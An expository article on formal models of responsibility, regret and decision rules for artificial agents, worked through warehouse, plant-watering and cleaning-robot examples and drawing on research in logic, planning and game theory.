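# Responsibility and regret in the decision rules of artificial agents

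## What it means for an artificial agent to answer for an outcome

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Examples include delivery robots and the software that drives a car. People are agents in the same sense, and most artificial agents work among them. Under the standard theory of choice, which comes from economics and statistics, an agent should weight the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, then take the option with the highest total.

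A smaller body of work, much of it in logic and game theory, starts from the fact that someone may later ask why an agent acted as it did. In this sense, an agent is accountable, or answerable, for an outcome if others can challenge its choice and the agent, or whoever speaks for it, must justify that choice. Designers can build the agent to take such challenges into account before it acts. Their proposals differ over what responsibility is and how much it should weigh against ordinary performance, but they share a few ideas, most of which can be introduced with one small invented example.

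### A robot, a worker and ten tasks

A robot has ten equally important tasks to finish in a warehouse. It shares the floor with a worker who will either help it or block it, and the robot cannot control which. The robot has four strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it may reach. The outcome is the number of tasks the robot has finished by the end of the shift.

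| Strategy | Tasks done if the worker helps | Tasks done if the worker blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Strategy A relies on the worker at every step. Strategy C avoids interfering with the worker and still finishes half the tasks. Strategy B is between the two, and Strategy D is a slower version of C.

The small table above can represent a long and complicated shift. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, define a strategy as a function from everything that has happened so far to the agent's next action. A starting state and one strategy for each agent therefore determine the whole course of events. Each row is a strategy of the robot, each column is a strategy of the worker, and each cell is the result of combining the two.

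D can be ruled out because C finishes five tasks to D's four whatever the worker does. B also beats D, seven to four, when the worker helps, and ties with it when the worker blocks. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if some alternative is never worse and is better in at least one case. Ruling out dominated strategies requires no probabilities and always leaves the agent an option, since, as Parker and colleagues point out, a finite set of distinct strategies always contains at least one that nothing dominates. Here A, B and C all remain. A does best if the worker helps and C does best if the worker blocks, while B beats C if the worker helps and A if the worker blocks.

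### Expected utility

To choose among A, B and C the robot needs something more. Suppose that records of earlier shifts put the chance of help at 80%. The expected utility of a strategy is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. If the value of an outcome is simply the number of tasks done, the sums are:

- A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- B: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4
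- C: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5
- D: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses A. This choice is not very sensitive to the estimate, since A remains best as long as the chance of help is above 4/7, or about 57%. Between 1/3 and 4/7 the best strategy is B, and below 1/3 it is C. D is never best, because C is one task better at every probability.

The rule owes much of its standing to a theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences among uncertain options satisfy certain axioms of consistency, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities that express the person's own degrees of belief (Giocoli, 2011). *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces how economists came to equate rationality with this way of choosing. The theorem does not guarantee that the beliefs are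 accurate, so a robot with a badly mistaken estimate of the worker can be perfectly consistent and still finish no tasks.

### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes there is no estimate worth using. The worker may be new, or the robot may meet a different person every day. One response is the maximin rule, under which the robot chooses the strategy whose worst possible result is best. The worst results are 0 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D, so the robot chooses C.

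The rule derives from the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who in the 1940s treated decisions under uncertainty as a game against Nature. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but he thought it "not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Most people around a working robot don't want it to lose either. Parker and colleagues consider settings where the others neither share the robot's goals nor want to thwart them.

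Savage made a sharper complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's work. Giocoli reports that Savage found this version of the rule "ultra-pessimistic", and that it could lead to the absurd result that no amount of evidence would change what the agent did. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot can find out beforehand whether the worker will help, but doing so takes a tenth of the time needed for a task. It could then follow A with a helpful worker and finish 9.9 tasks, or follow C with an obstructive one and finish 4.9. A maximin robot will not find out, because the worst result of doing so is 4.9 tasks, while following C without finding out guarantees 5. Even if finding out took no time, the robot would have no reason to do it, because the worst case would still be 5.

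Savage's remedy was to change the quantity that the rule looks at. Write I(a, s) for the income from act a when the state of the world is s. The loss from a in that state is then

L(a, s) = max I(a′, s) − I(a, s),

where the maximum runs over all the acts a′ that were available. Decision theorists now usually call this quantity regret: the gap between the result obtained and the best the agent could have obtained against the same behaviour of the others. Minimax regret is the rule that picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Parker and colleagues credit the idea to two independent sources, Savage's review and Niehans (1948), in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen*, a paper on how prices form when expectations are uncertain.

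In the warehouse, the best possible result is ten tasks if the worker helps and five if the worker blocks. Subtracting each entry of the first table from the best entry in its column gives the regrets.

| Strategy | Regret if the worker helps | Regret if the worker blocks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |
| C | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |
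| D | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 |

A robot that minimises its largest possible regret chooses B. It would also give up a tenth of a task to learn what the worker will do, since its regret would then be 0.1 in either case.

The regret rule differs from maximin here because an obstructive worker puts five of the ten tasks out of reach of every strategy. Maximin counts those five tasks against the robot, whereas regret leaves them out and counts the five tasks that C leaves undone when help is available. If the best attainable result were the same in both columns, regret would be that number minus the tasks done, and the two rules would always agree.

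Savage's argument for this rule bears directly on accountability. He did not think a single person needed the rule, because a single person always has some opinion about what is likely. A group has no common opinion, so, on Giocoli's account, Savage recommended the rule to groups as a compromise under which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" is as small as possible. Suppose the robot has two supervisors, one certain that the worker will help and the other certain that the worker will block. The first believes that strategy C gives up five tasks, and the second believes the same of A. B gives up three tasks if the first supervisor is right and only one if the second is. An agent that must justify its choice to people with different beliefs is in much the same position as Savage's group.

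Savage later gave up on the rule. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure, and in the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices. He was disappointed with the rule as a foundation for statistics, where he had hoped it would replace prior probabilities, but part of his criticism also applies to robots. If the 80% estimate is sound, a robot that follows B completes 1.6 fewer tasks a shift on average than one that follows A, because it ignores something it knows. At a true rate of 50%, B averages 5.5 tasks against 5 for both A and C. At 20%, B averages 4.6, a little below C's 5 and well above A's 2. B therefore gives some protection against a bad estimate, and whether that is worth completing fewer tasks when the estimate is sound depends on how far one trusts the records.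 Adding an option to the list can also change which of the old options the rule selects.

### Before the event and after it

Suppose the robot followed A, the worker blocked it, and all ten tasks are undone. Responsibility attribution means deciding, after an outcome, which agents are responsible for it and to what degree. Both the robot and the worker are candidates here, because the robot would have finished five tasks by following C and all ten with the worker's help. Attributing responsibility may help in assigning sanctions or rewards. In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, a survey of formal approaches, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) note that tracing the causes of an outcome can also show how to avoid a repeat.

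But the robot cannot use attribution at the start of the shift, because there is no outcome yet for it to be responsible for. It can instead anticipate responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) introduced a way for an agent to work out, before acting, whether a plan could make it responsible for some outcome, given everything the other agents might do. The procedure applies the attribution test to each possible future. If the robot follows strategy A and the worker helps, there is no task that the robot could have finished but did not. If the worker blocks, there are five. The same test gives at most three avoidable failures for B, five for C and six for D.

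These are again the largest regrets. The match is not a coincidence of the numbers, and Parker and colleagues prove a general version of it for one notion of responsibility.

Another advantage of anticipation is that it requires less knowledge about other agents. To attribute responsibility in their models, Parker and colleagues must know the strategies that all the agents actually followed, and they admit that this is a very strong requirement when some of the agents are human. An agent that anticipates needs only a list of what the others might do. The list should be complete, however, and without probabilities, a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one.

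Anticipating responsibility is easy to confuse with having what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a sea captain, who has a duty to keep the ship safe, to distinguish duties from backward-looking responsibility, which concerns things that have happened or that one supposes have happened. An agent that anticipates responsibility is predicting a backward-looking judgment. It can foresee that someone will ask about the ten tasks without having a duty to finish them.

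### The power to do otherwise

The judgments in the warehouse all relied on what philosophers call the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have done otherwise. Dastani and Yazdanpanah illustrate it with a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If the car could have turned away, its driving software may be responsible for the accident. If the brakes had failed and there were railings on both sides of the road, nothing the software decided would have made a difference, so by this principle it is not responsible.

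The principle must be made more precise before a machine can apply it, because "could have done otherwise" has at least two readings. In the models of Parker and colleagues, passive responsibility, or letting an outcome happen, requires only that a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outcome if everyone else had behaved the same way. Shi and Naumov use a stricter definition, which requires the agent to have had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

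The difference matters even in the warehouse example. Suppose the robot followed C, the worker helped, and the robot finished five tasks. On the first reading, the robot is responsible for finishing fewer than seven, because A or B would have finished at least seven with the worker's help, but on the second it is not, because no strategy guarantees seven. Regret belongs with the first reading because both hold the behaviour of others fixed.

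Shi and Naumov use a real case, a prisoner's 2014 petition for clemency in Montana, where the governor could grant clemency only if a board recommended it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the prisoner's continued imprisonment because he could have ended it. The board is not responsible, because it could not secure a release on its own. If the board instead rejects the petition, it is still not responsible on the stricter reading, for the same reason. On the looser reading, the board's responsibility depends on whether the governor would have granted clemency if the board had let him decide, which only the governor can know.

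The principle that agents are responsible only for what they could have avoided is controversial. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample that philosophers still dispute. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but prefers not to reveal this, so he will intervene only if Jones seems about to decide against the act. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would have been without Black. Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have a slight alternative, because he could have begun to decide differently and so caused Black to intervene. If Frankfurt is right, any test based only on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome will sometimes clear a responsible agent. Jones would still count as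 responsible in the active sense, which consists in making an outcome happen whatever the others do. Planning models often define active responsibility alongside the passive kind.

### What "responsible" leaves out

Even if these tests were perfect, they would not amount to a theory of blame. Dastani and Yazdanpanah take three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees: the agent must be autonomous, act with intention and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Formal models deal mainly with the last two conditions. Few people would say that a delivery robot can tell right from wrong, and no calculation on the table of tasks could help show whether it can.

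Researchers who build formal models of responsibility generally acknowledge that these models do not settle moral or legal responsibility. Parker and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, which requires only that the agent's actions contributed to the outcome, from agentive responsibility, which also requires that the agent knew they could or would contribute to it. They consider agentive responsibility necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they do not try to formalise because philosophers disagree so widely about its criteria. Shi and Naumov similarly separate causal from legal responsibility, noting that young children, animals and autonomous machines may all be causally responsible for an outcome without being proper subjects of legal responsibility. Dastani and Yazdanpanah leave the assignment of responsibility to the courts, which they think formal tools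 can at best assist.

Saying that the robot is responsible for five undone tasks therefore means only that a different strategy would have finished them, and perhaps that the robot had the information to see that this might happen. Whether anyone deserves blame, or should pay for the late deliveries, is a separate question.

A maximising agent can always offer the excuse that its choice had the highest expected utility. This was true of the robot that followed A, given its 80% estimate. Dastani and Yazdanpanah discuss a car that does not run off the road to save a pedestrian, because its manufacturer built it to put its passengers' safety first. They ask whether the car escapes responsibility because the alternative was irrational given its preferences. They leave the question open, but doubt that the manufacturer's design can settle it. Their doubt is reasonable, because a maximising agent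 never passes over an option that it ranks higher than the one it takes. If that were enough to show that the agent had no real alternative, no such agent would ever be responsible for anything.

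## Planning around one outcome when others may interfere

One way to stop an agent from using its own preferences as an excuse is to leave them out of the test. In their 2023 work on planning, Parker and colleagues ask what the agent was able to do and what would have happened if it had done it, regardless of whether it would ever have wanted to.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of test to a robot that looks after a plant. The robot can water the plant in the morning, in the afternoon, at both times or not at all. It may rain in either half of the day, and the robot can neither control nor predict the rain. The plant dies if it gets no water all day.

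A program needs an exact statement of that outcome. Both groups of researchers use linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a record of what was true at each step, and here the steps are the two halves of the day. Let w be true in any half-day in which the plant gets water. LTLf adds a few operators about time to the usual "not", "and" and "or":

- F w: w is true now or at some later step.
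- G w: w is true at every step from now to the end.
- X w: there is a next step, and w is true in it.
- p U q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

The plant survives if F w is true of the day and dies if G ¬w is true of it, where ¬ means "not". A formula can also describe an order of events. If f means that the robot fills its can, then ¬w U f means that it does so at some point, with no watering before then.

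### Making the plant die and letting it die

In the model of Parker and colleagues, a plan is a fixed list of actions, one for each step. The weather can count as one more agent with a plan of its own. Write H(p, q) for the course of events when the agent follows plan p and everyone else follows q. For an outcome ω, the definitions are:

- Active responsibility: ω occurs in H(p, q′) for every q′ that the others might follow, and some other combination of plans would have avoided ω.
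- Passive responsibility: ω occurs in H(p, q), but would not have occurred in H(p′, q) for some other plan p′.
- Contributive responsibility: ω occurs, and the agent belongs to a group whose plans together guarantee ω, although the plans of the rest of the group do not.

The second half of the definition of active responsibility is there to exclude the inevitable. No agent is responsible for the sunrise.

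Suppose the robot never waters the plant, the day stays dry and the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible for the death, because watering would have saved the plant in the same weather, but not actively responsible, because rain could have saved it. If the plant were in a greenhouse, where rain can't reach it, the robot would also be actively responsible, because its plan would have made the plant's death certain. If the robot instead waters the plant in the morning, it is actively responsible for the plant getting water, as long as a dry day was possible.

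Contributive responsibility covers cases in which more agents take part than are needed to cause the outcome. Parker and colleagues describe three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man guarantees the fall by himself, and no man could have prevented it by stopping, so none is actively or passively responsible. Similarly, suppose that the robot, the rain and a neighbour's sprinkler all water the plant, and any two of them would be enough to drown it. The robot is then contributively responsible, because the robot and the rain together guarantee the drowning and the rain alone does not.

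These three definitions are causal, and their agentive variants add a condition about knowledge. In the greenhouse example, the robot might not know whether the owner watered the plant before leaving for work. If the owner forgot and the robot does nothing, the plant dies. The robot is then actively responsible in the causal sense, because its plan made the death certain from the actual starting state, but not in the agentive sense, because for all it knew the plant had already been watered.

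For passive and contributive responsibility, the extra condition changes nothing. The agents in this model know what every action does and never rule out the true starting state, so they could have recognised whatever happens as possible. Parker and colleagues would find it more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model contains no probabilities.

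### Anticipating responsibility for the plant

A plan involves anticipated responsibility of a given kind if the agent would bear that responsibility for at least one starting state it considers possible and one set of plans for the other agents. Never watering the plant involves anticipated passive responsibility for its death, because the day may be dry, but every plan that includes watering avoids this.

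Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has some plan that does not anticipate agentive active responsibility for a given outcome. They suggest that designers could therefore verify that a machine will never be actively responsible for violating some value. This would guarantee little in the plant example. A robot that avoided only active responsibility could still never water the plant, because the plant's death is not certain as long as rain is possible.

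Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding. Parker and colleagues show that if an agent has a plan that it knows will guarantee a good outcome, the plans that guarantee it are exactly those that carry no risk of passive responsibility if that outcome does not occur. In the plant example, these are the plans that include watering.

The same test can coordinate agents that cannot communicate. Suppose the plant gets water only if one robot brings the can and another opens the tap. If the first robot stays away and the second opens the tap, the first is passively responsible for the plant's death. If the first brings the can and the tap stays shut, it is not responsible, because it could not have saved the plant. Bringing the can is therefore the first robot's only safe plan. By the same reasoning, the second robot's only safe plan is to open the tap, so both do their part and the plant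 gets water.

The general theorem is that if some joint plan could achieve a shared goal, and every agent follows a plan that does not anticipate passive responsibility for the goal's failure, then the goal succeeds. To see why, suppose that every agent follows such a plan and an achievable goal still fails. The plans of all the agents together guarantee the failure, while the plans of an empty group do not. If agents are removed from the group one at a time, the guarantee must therefore disappear at some point. Suppose it disappears when Ann is removed. With the plans of the remaining group held fixed, Ann and the agents removed before her could have acted so that the goal succeeded. Now suppose those other agents act that way while Ann keeps her original plan. The goal still fails, because the group with Ann in it guarantees failure, but Ann could have prevented the failure single-handedly.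 Her plan therefore anticipated passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem assumes that every agent has a safe plan, but often some agent has none. Suppose that two robots can each water a plant that must get water exactly once. Whether a robot waters the plant or holds back, the other may do the same, and the plant will get water twice or not at all. Either robot could therefore be passively responsible whatever it does, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem is much more useful when each agent has an obvious part to play than when the agents must divide the work or take turns.

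Considering only one outcome also has a drawback, as Parker and colleagues' own example shows. Two cars approach a junction and collide if both set off at once. Each is then passively responsible for the collision, because it could have waited for one step. A car that waits forever can never be responsible for a collision, but it is actively responsible for never crossing. A test for one outcome gives no way to weigh these two responsibilities against each other.

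### Running the test on a planner

Parker and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan anticipates passive responsibility is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case. Here a proposed answer consists of a starting state, plans for the other agents and a better plan for the agent itself. Ordinary planning for a single agent is also NP-complete, so in the worst case the test is not a harder kind of problem than planning.

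Attributing passive responsibility after the event is also NP-complete. Contributive responsibility is unusual in that the available method for attributing it afterwards is harder than the one for anticipating it. To attribute it, the computer must find the right group among exponentially many and then check what that group guarantees, which puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe to be larger than NP. Anticipating it is easier because the test for passive responsibility answers both questions. The argument about Ann shows that a plan which anticipates contributive responsibility also anticipates passive responsibility, and the converse follows from the definitions.

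Parker and colleagues also outline how to run these tests on existing planning software, which reads problems in a standard format called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). To test whether the robot was passively responsible, a user first checks that the plant dies under the actual plans. The user then holds the weather fixed and gives the planner the goal of keeping the plant alive. If the planner finds a plan for the robot, the robot was passively responsible.

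To check for anticipation before the weather is known, the user duplicates every object, creating two copies of the day that must have the same weather. The plant must die in the copy where the robot follows its intended plan and live in the copy where the robot may do anything. If the planner can satisfy all these conditions, the intended plan anticipates passive responsibility. PDDL does not allow nested temporal operators, so it cannot express every LTLf outcome, and Parker and colleagues left a full implementation for later.

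### Choosing between plans by regret

A yes-or-no test is little help in choosing a plan when every plan fails it. *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, a 2023 workshop paper by Parker, therefore uses anticipated responsibility to rank plans. The agent has several values, each expressed as an LTLf formula, and some matter more than others.

The most obvious method is to list every value that each plan could make the agent responsible for violating, in any future, and choose the plan with the least serious list. Parker shows that this method can select the worse plan. Suppose there are three values. Plan P always violates exactly one of them, and the other agent's behaviour determines which. Plan Q always violates the two most important. P is better whatever the other agent does, but the method selects Q because P's list contains all three values, even though P could never violate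 them together, and Q's list contains only two.

In Parker's alternative, the agent considers each possible future separately and works out which values it would be passively responsible for violating or satisfying. It then chooses the plan whose worst such result is least bad. This is minimax regret with a ranking instead of numerical utilities. A stricter version, which Parker calls consistent regret, counts a set of violations only if one alternative plan would have avoided them all. Under both versions, the agent can still prefer a plan that is worse in every case if the relative importance of two values depends on a third.

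Parker compared these rules in a simulation. Two agents each chose one of four actions, and the program decided at random which of four values, A to D, each pair of actions would satisfy. In the first experiment, both agents gave A a weight of 40, B 10, C 0 and D −50. The second experiment changed the weights slightly for one agent. In the third, one agent gave its highest weight, 40, to B, and the other gave it to C. Each pairing of rules ran for 100,000 rounds. An optimistic agent chose the action with the best possible result, and a pessimistic agent followed the maximin rule. The table gives the average scores with two kinds of partner.

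| Rule | Same weights, optimistic partner | Same weights, random partner | Conflicting weights, optimistic partner | Conflicting weights, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9 | 19 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 21.4 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| Regret | 24.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 29.4 | 13.7 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Random | 9.2 | −0.1 | 5.5 | 0 |

Two optimists do well together when they want the same thing, because both aim for the same result. Consistent regret did best with a random partner in all three experiments, and with most partners when the weights conflicted. Parker reports that optimistic agents did best with every non-random partner in the first two experiments, but in the second, consistent regret scored 26.4 with an optimistic partner, while optimism scored 24. A planner that chose for both agents at once scored 48.5, 47.3 and 44.4 in the three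 experiments, far above any pair that chose separately.

The simulation provides little evidence about what regret adds to expected utility, because none of its agents maximised expected utility. When the partner picks each action equally often, an agent that knows this and maximises its expected score will by definition do at least as well, on average, as one that minimises regret. Parker calls the experiment preliminary and notes that it covers only one-step plans in a completely random setting.

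### When the robot can react

A fixed plan cannot respond to the weather. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) replaces plans with strategies, so the robot can observe the morning's rain before it decides about the afternoon. In each half-day, the robot moves first and the weather moves second. The robot also has an environment specification, an LTLf formula that describes what the weather may do.

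Suppose the plant now needs water exactly once, and rain is possible at any time. Rain and the robot's watering are counted separately. The table shows how many times the plant gets water, so a strategy succeeds where the entry is 1.

| Strategy | Dry day | Rain in the morning only | Rain in the afternoon only | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Morning only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
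| Afternoon only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait and see | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Morning and afternoon | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

"Wait and see" means that the robot does nothing in the morning and waters in the afternoon only if no rain has fallen. A robot with a fixed plan cannot do this. "Wait and see" improves on "afternoon only" because the robot does not water after a wet morning.

De Giacomo and colleagues take three grades of strategy from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science in which programs construct strategies from a description of the goal. A winning strategy achieves the goal against every permitted behaviour of the environment. A dominant strategy achieves it against every permitted behaviour that some strategy could succeed against. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. When the goal was only to keep the plant from drying out, watering in the morning was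 a winning strategy. When the goal is exactly one watering, no strategy wins, because if it rains both times, the plant gets too much water whatever the robot does.

These grades correspond to kinds of responsibility. In particular, a robot's strategy s is dominant for the goal of avoiding ω exactly when s never makes the robot passively responsible for ω. Suppose s never makes the robot passively responsible for ω. Then there is no permitted environment strategy e against which s leads to ω and some other strategy s′ avoids it. So whenever any s′ avoids ω against a permitted e, s also avoids it, which means s is dominant. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

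If the goal is exactly one watering, the robot has no dominant strategy. It must water at some point on a dry day, but not at all on a day when rain falls only in the afternoon. It has to decide before it can tell these days apart, so on one of them it will be passively responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues note that dominant strategies rarely exist for LTLf goals, so some risk of passive responsibility is often unavoidable. They are rare because they require that, whenever success is possible but not certain, exactly one move keeps it possible. In the morning, the robot has two such moves, watering and waiting.

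A best-effort strategy, by contrast, always exists. This is certain when there are finitely many strategies, as in the warehouse. A task with no fixed length may allow infinitely many, and for that case De Giacomo and colleagues rely on earlier work by Benjamin Aminof, De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin. At each point in a history, success is either guaranteed if the robot plays correctly, possible but not guaranteed, or impossible. The robot can build a best-effort strategy by guaranteeing success wherever it can. Where success is only possible, it follows any strategy that might still work, and chooses again if that strategy can no longer work.

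No alternative dominates a strategy of this kind. An alternative could do better only by departing from it at a point where success was possible but not certain. Because the environment can respond differently to the departure and to the original move, there is some permitted environment in which the alternative fails and the original strategy succeeds.

This argument assumes that the environment can respond to the robot, which is sometimes strange. In the table, "wait and see" succeeds on dry days and on days with rain only in the morning, while "morning only" succeeds only on dry days. Although "morning only" therefore looks dominated, De Giacomo and colleagues classify it as a best-effort strategy, because their model permits weather that stays dry if the robot waters in the morning and brings rain twice if it does not. A human colleague might respond to the robot in this way, but the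 weather does not. A designer could not exclude such weather with an environment specification, because a specification restricts individual histories, and every pattern of rain is possible whatever the robot does. The model therefore counts "morning only" as a reasonable choice, though someone who knows that the robot's actions don't affect the weather would not.

### Strong responsibility and what it costs to check

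Since dominant strategies are rare, De Giacomo and colleagues define a narrower notion, strong passive responsibility. A robot bears this responsibility for an outcome ω if ω occurs and the robot had an alternative that would have avoided ω on this occasion and done no worse on any other. Not knowing what the weather would do is therefore no excuse. A strategy carries no risk of strong passive responsibility exactly when it is best-effort.

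The robot should always follow a best-effort strategy for avoiding the bad outcome. Every best-effort strategy is dominant if a dominant strategy exists, and winning if a winning strategy exists. The robot therefore avoids ordinary passive responsibility whenever it can, and always avoids strong passive responsibility.

To check a given strategy, the algorithms first translate formulas into automata, machines that read a history step by step and accept it if it satisfies the formula. The check for dominance looks for two histories, one in which the robot follows its strategy and ω occurs, and another in which it follows some alternative and ω does not occur. The environment must behave identically in both until the robot's actions differ. If such a pair exists, the strategy is not dominant. The PDDL method similarly used two copies of the day, but it required the weather to be identical throughout.

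The check for best effort treats the task as a game on a graph. It computes the positions from which the robot can force success and those from which success is possible but not guaranteed. It then examines every position that the given strategy can reach. The strategy passes if it always succeeds from positions where the robot can force success and can still succeed from positions where success is only possible.

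| Question about a given strategy | What the algorithm checks | Cost in the length of the outcome formula | Cost in the length of the environment specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot actively responsible for ω? | Whether the strategy forces ω, and whether ω was avoidable | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does it risk passive responsibility? | Whether the strategy is not dominant | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
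| Does it risk strong passive responsibility? | Whether the strategy is not best-effort | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The memory needed for PSPACE problems grows moderately with the input, though the time may grow exponentially. For 2EXPTIME problems, the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion when n is 5 and about 18 quintillion when n is 6. These are worst cases, and the computation needed grows only moderately with the size of the strategy. Constructing a winning, dominant or best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete in each case, so best effort is not a harder class of problem for anyone who already uses automatic synthesis. The results are theoretical, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not report running the algorithms.

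De Giacomo and colleagues also use these checks to attribute responsibility after the event. An observer usually knows what the weather did, but not what it would have done if the robot had acted differently. They therefore hold the robot passively responsible if, under at least one weather strategy that fits the record, it could have avoided the outcome by following a different strategy.

The definition of strong responsibility and the theorem about it can give different answers. Suppose the robot waters the plant in the morning, rain falls only in the afternoon, and the plant gets water twice. The definition compares strategies over all permitted weather. "Morning only" counts as best-effort, so the robot is not strongly responsible. The theorem tests whether the strategy is best-effort against the weather that fits the record. Against that weather, "morning only" always fails and "never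 water" sometimes succeeds, so the robot is strongly responsible. The theorem gives the same result whenever the record ends in a bad outcome that some other strategy might have avoided, so it uses hindsight to turn every case of ordinary passive responsibility into a strong one. A designer who wants to avoid holding a robot strongly responsible for a reasonable choice should use the definition.

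### What the robot must know

All these verdicts depend on the environment specification. De Giacomo and colleagues consider a version in which rain is certain. The plant will then get water whatever the robot does, so a robot that never waters it runs no risk of responsibility. If the specification is wrong and the day stays dry, the plant dies, but the robot is still not responsible under the test, and any fault would lie with whoever wrote the specification.

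The specification only separates the possible from the impossible, although work such as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds probabilities. The robot must also see everything the weather has done so far and know what each of its own actions does. When several robots share the plant, each must treat the others as part of its environment, an extension that De Giacomo and colleagues leave to future work.

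### Requiring an actual contribution

Passive responsibility depends on what an agent could have prevented, so an agent can be responsible without having done anything. Karimian's master's thesis at the University of Regina, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in Situation Calculus* (2025), adds a test of what each agent actually contributed. It uses a version of the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, in which all the agents act at the same time.

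The test starts from the final moves that produced the outcome and works backwards to the earlier moves that made them possible or effective. At each step it keeps only a smallest set of moves that would have been enough and replaces the others with waiting, which has no effect. The result is a causal chain, and an outcome may have more than one. A group is causally responsible if every member contributed a move other than waiting to the same chain. Combined responsibility requires both causal and passive responsibility.

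In Karimian's example of an attempted murder, two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have served it a moment later.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
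| The guard | No | Yes | No |

Only the combined test singles out the killers. Its acquittal of the waiter is harder to defend, because it depends on the killer who was ready to step in. If the waiter had known about the poison and served the drink willingly, the waiter would be in the position of Frankfurt's Jones, who acted for his own reasons but could not have changed the result. The combined test would still acquit the waiter, because Karimian's model does not represent what agents know or intend.

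Under this test, the robot that lets the plant die is also not responsible. On a dry day it could prevent the plant's death, but like the guard, it has no move in any causal chain, because doing nothing is never a cause on Karimian's account. That is a poor result for a machine whose only job is to water the plant. Karimian suggests that a logic of obligations might explain why a daycare worker should bear more responsibility than other bystanders, but leaves this to future work. Such a logic would also have to distinguish the watering robot from a robot vacuum cleaner that passes the plant every morning but has no duty to water it.

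## Excuses and regret in a cleaning robot with several duties

The car that waits forever at a junction avoids responsibility for a collision but becomes responsible for never crossing. An agent that has to weigh those two failures needs a ranking of its duties. Parker and colleagues (2024) add such a ranking to the model and also allow an excuse to count against an accusation.

Parker and colleagues use the example of Anna, a cleaning robot with five tasks to do in a busy public place such as a shopping centre or an airport. They only number the tasks, but these could be mopping the floor, emptying the bins, wiping the tables, cleaning the windows and refilling the soap. People around Anna, such as a customer called Ben, may help or hinder it.

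### Ranked duties

Each duty is an LTLf formula, and the designer sorts the duties into ranks. To compare two outcomes, the robot scores each one at the top rank, adding a point for every duty met and subtracting a point for every duty violated. The outcome with the higher score is better. If the scores are equal, the robot scores the outcomes at the next rank. One duty therefore outweighs any number of duties at lower ranks, while duties of the same rank count equally.

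The scheme goes back to *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023), which describes a childcare robot that shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The robot's two top-ranked duties are to make sure that Adam ends up with at least one toy and that Beth does too. The next duty is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and the last is that both children end up with the same number of toys. If the robot has only one toy, it should give it to one of the children, which meets one of the two top duties but violates equality. If the designer instead ranks equality first and the duties to give each child a toy last, the robot should keep the toy.

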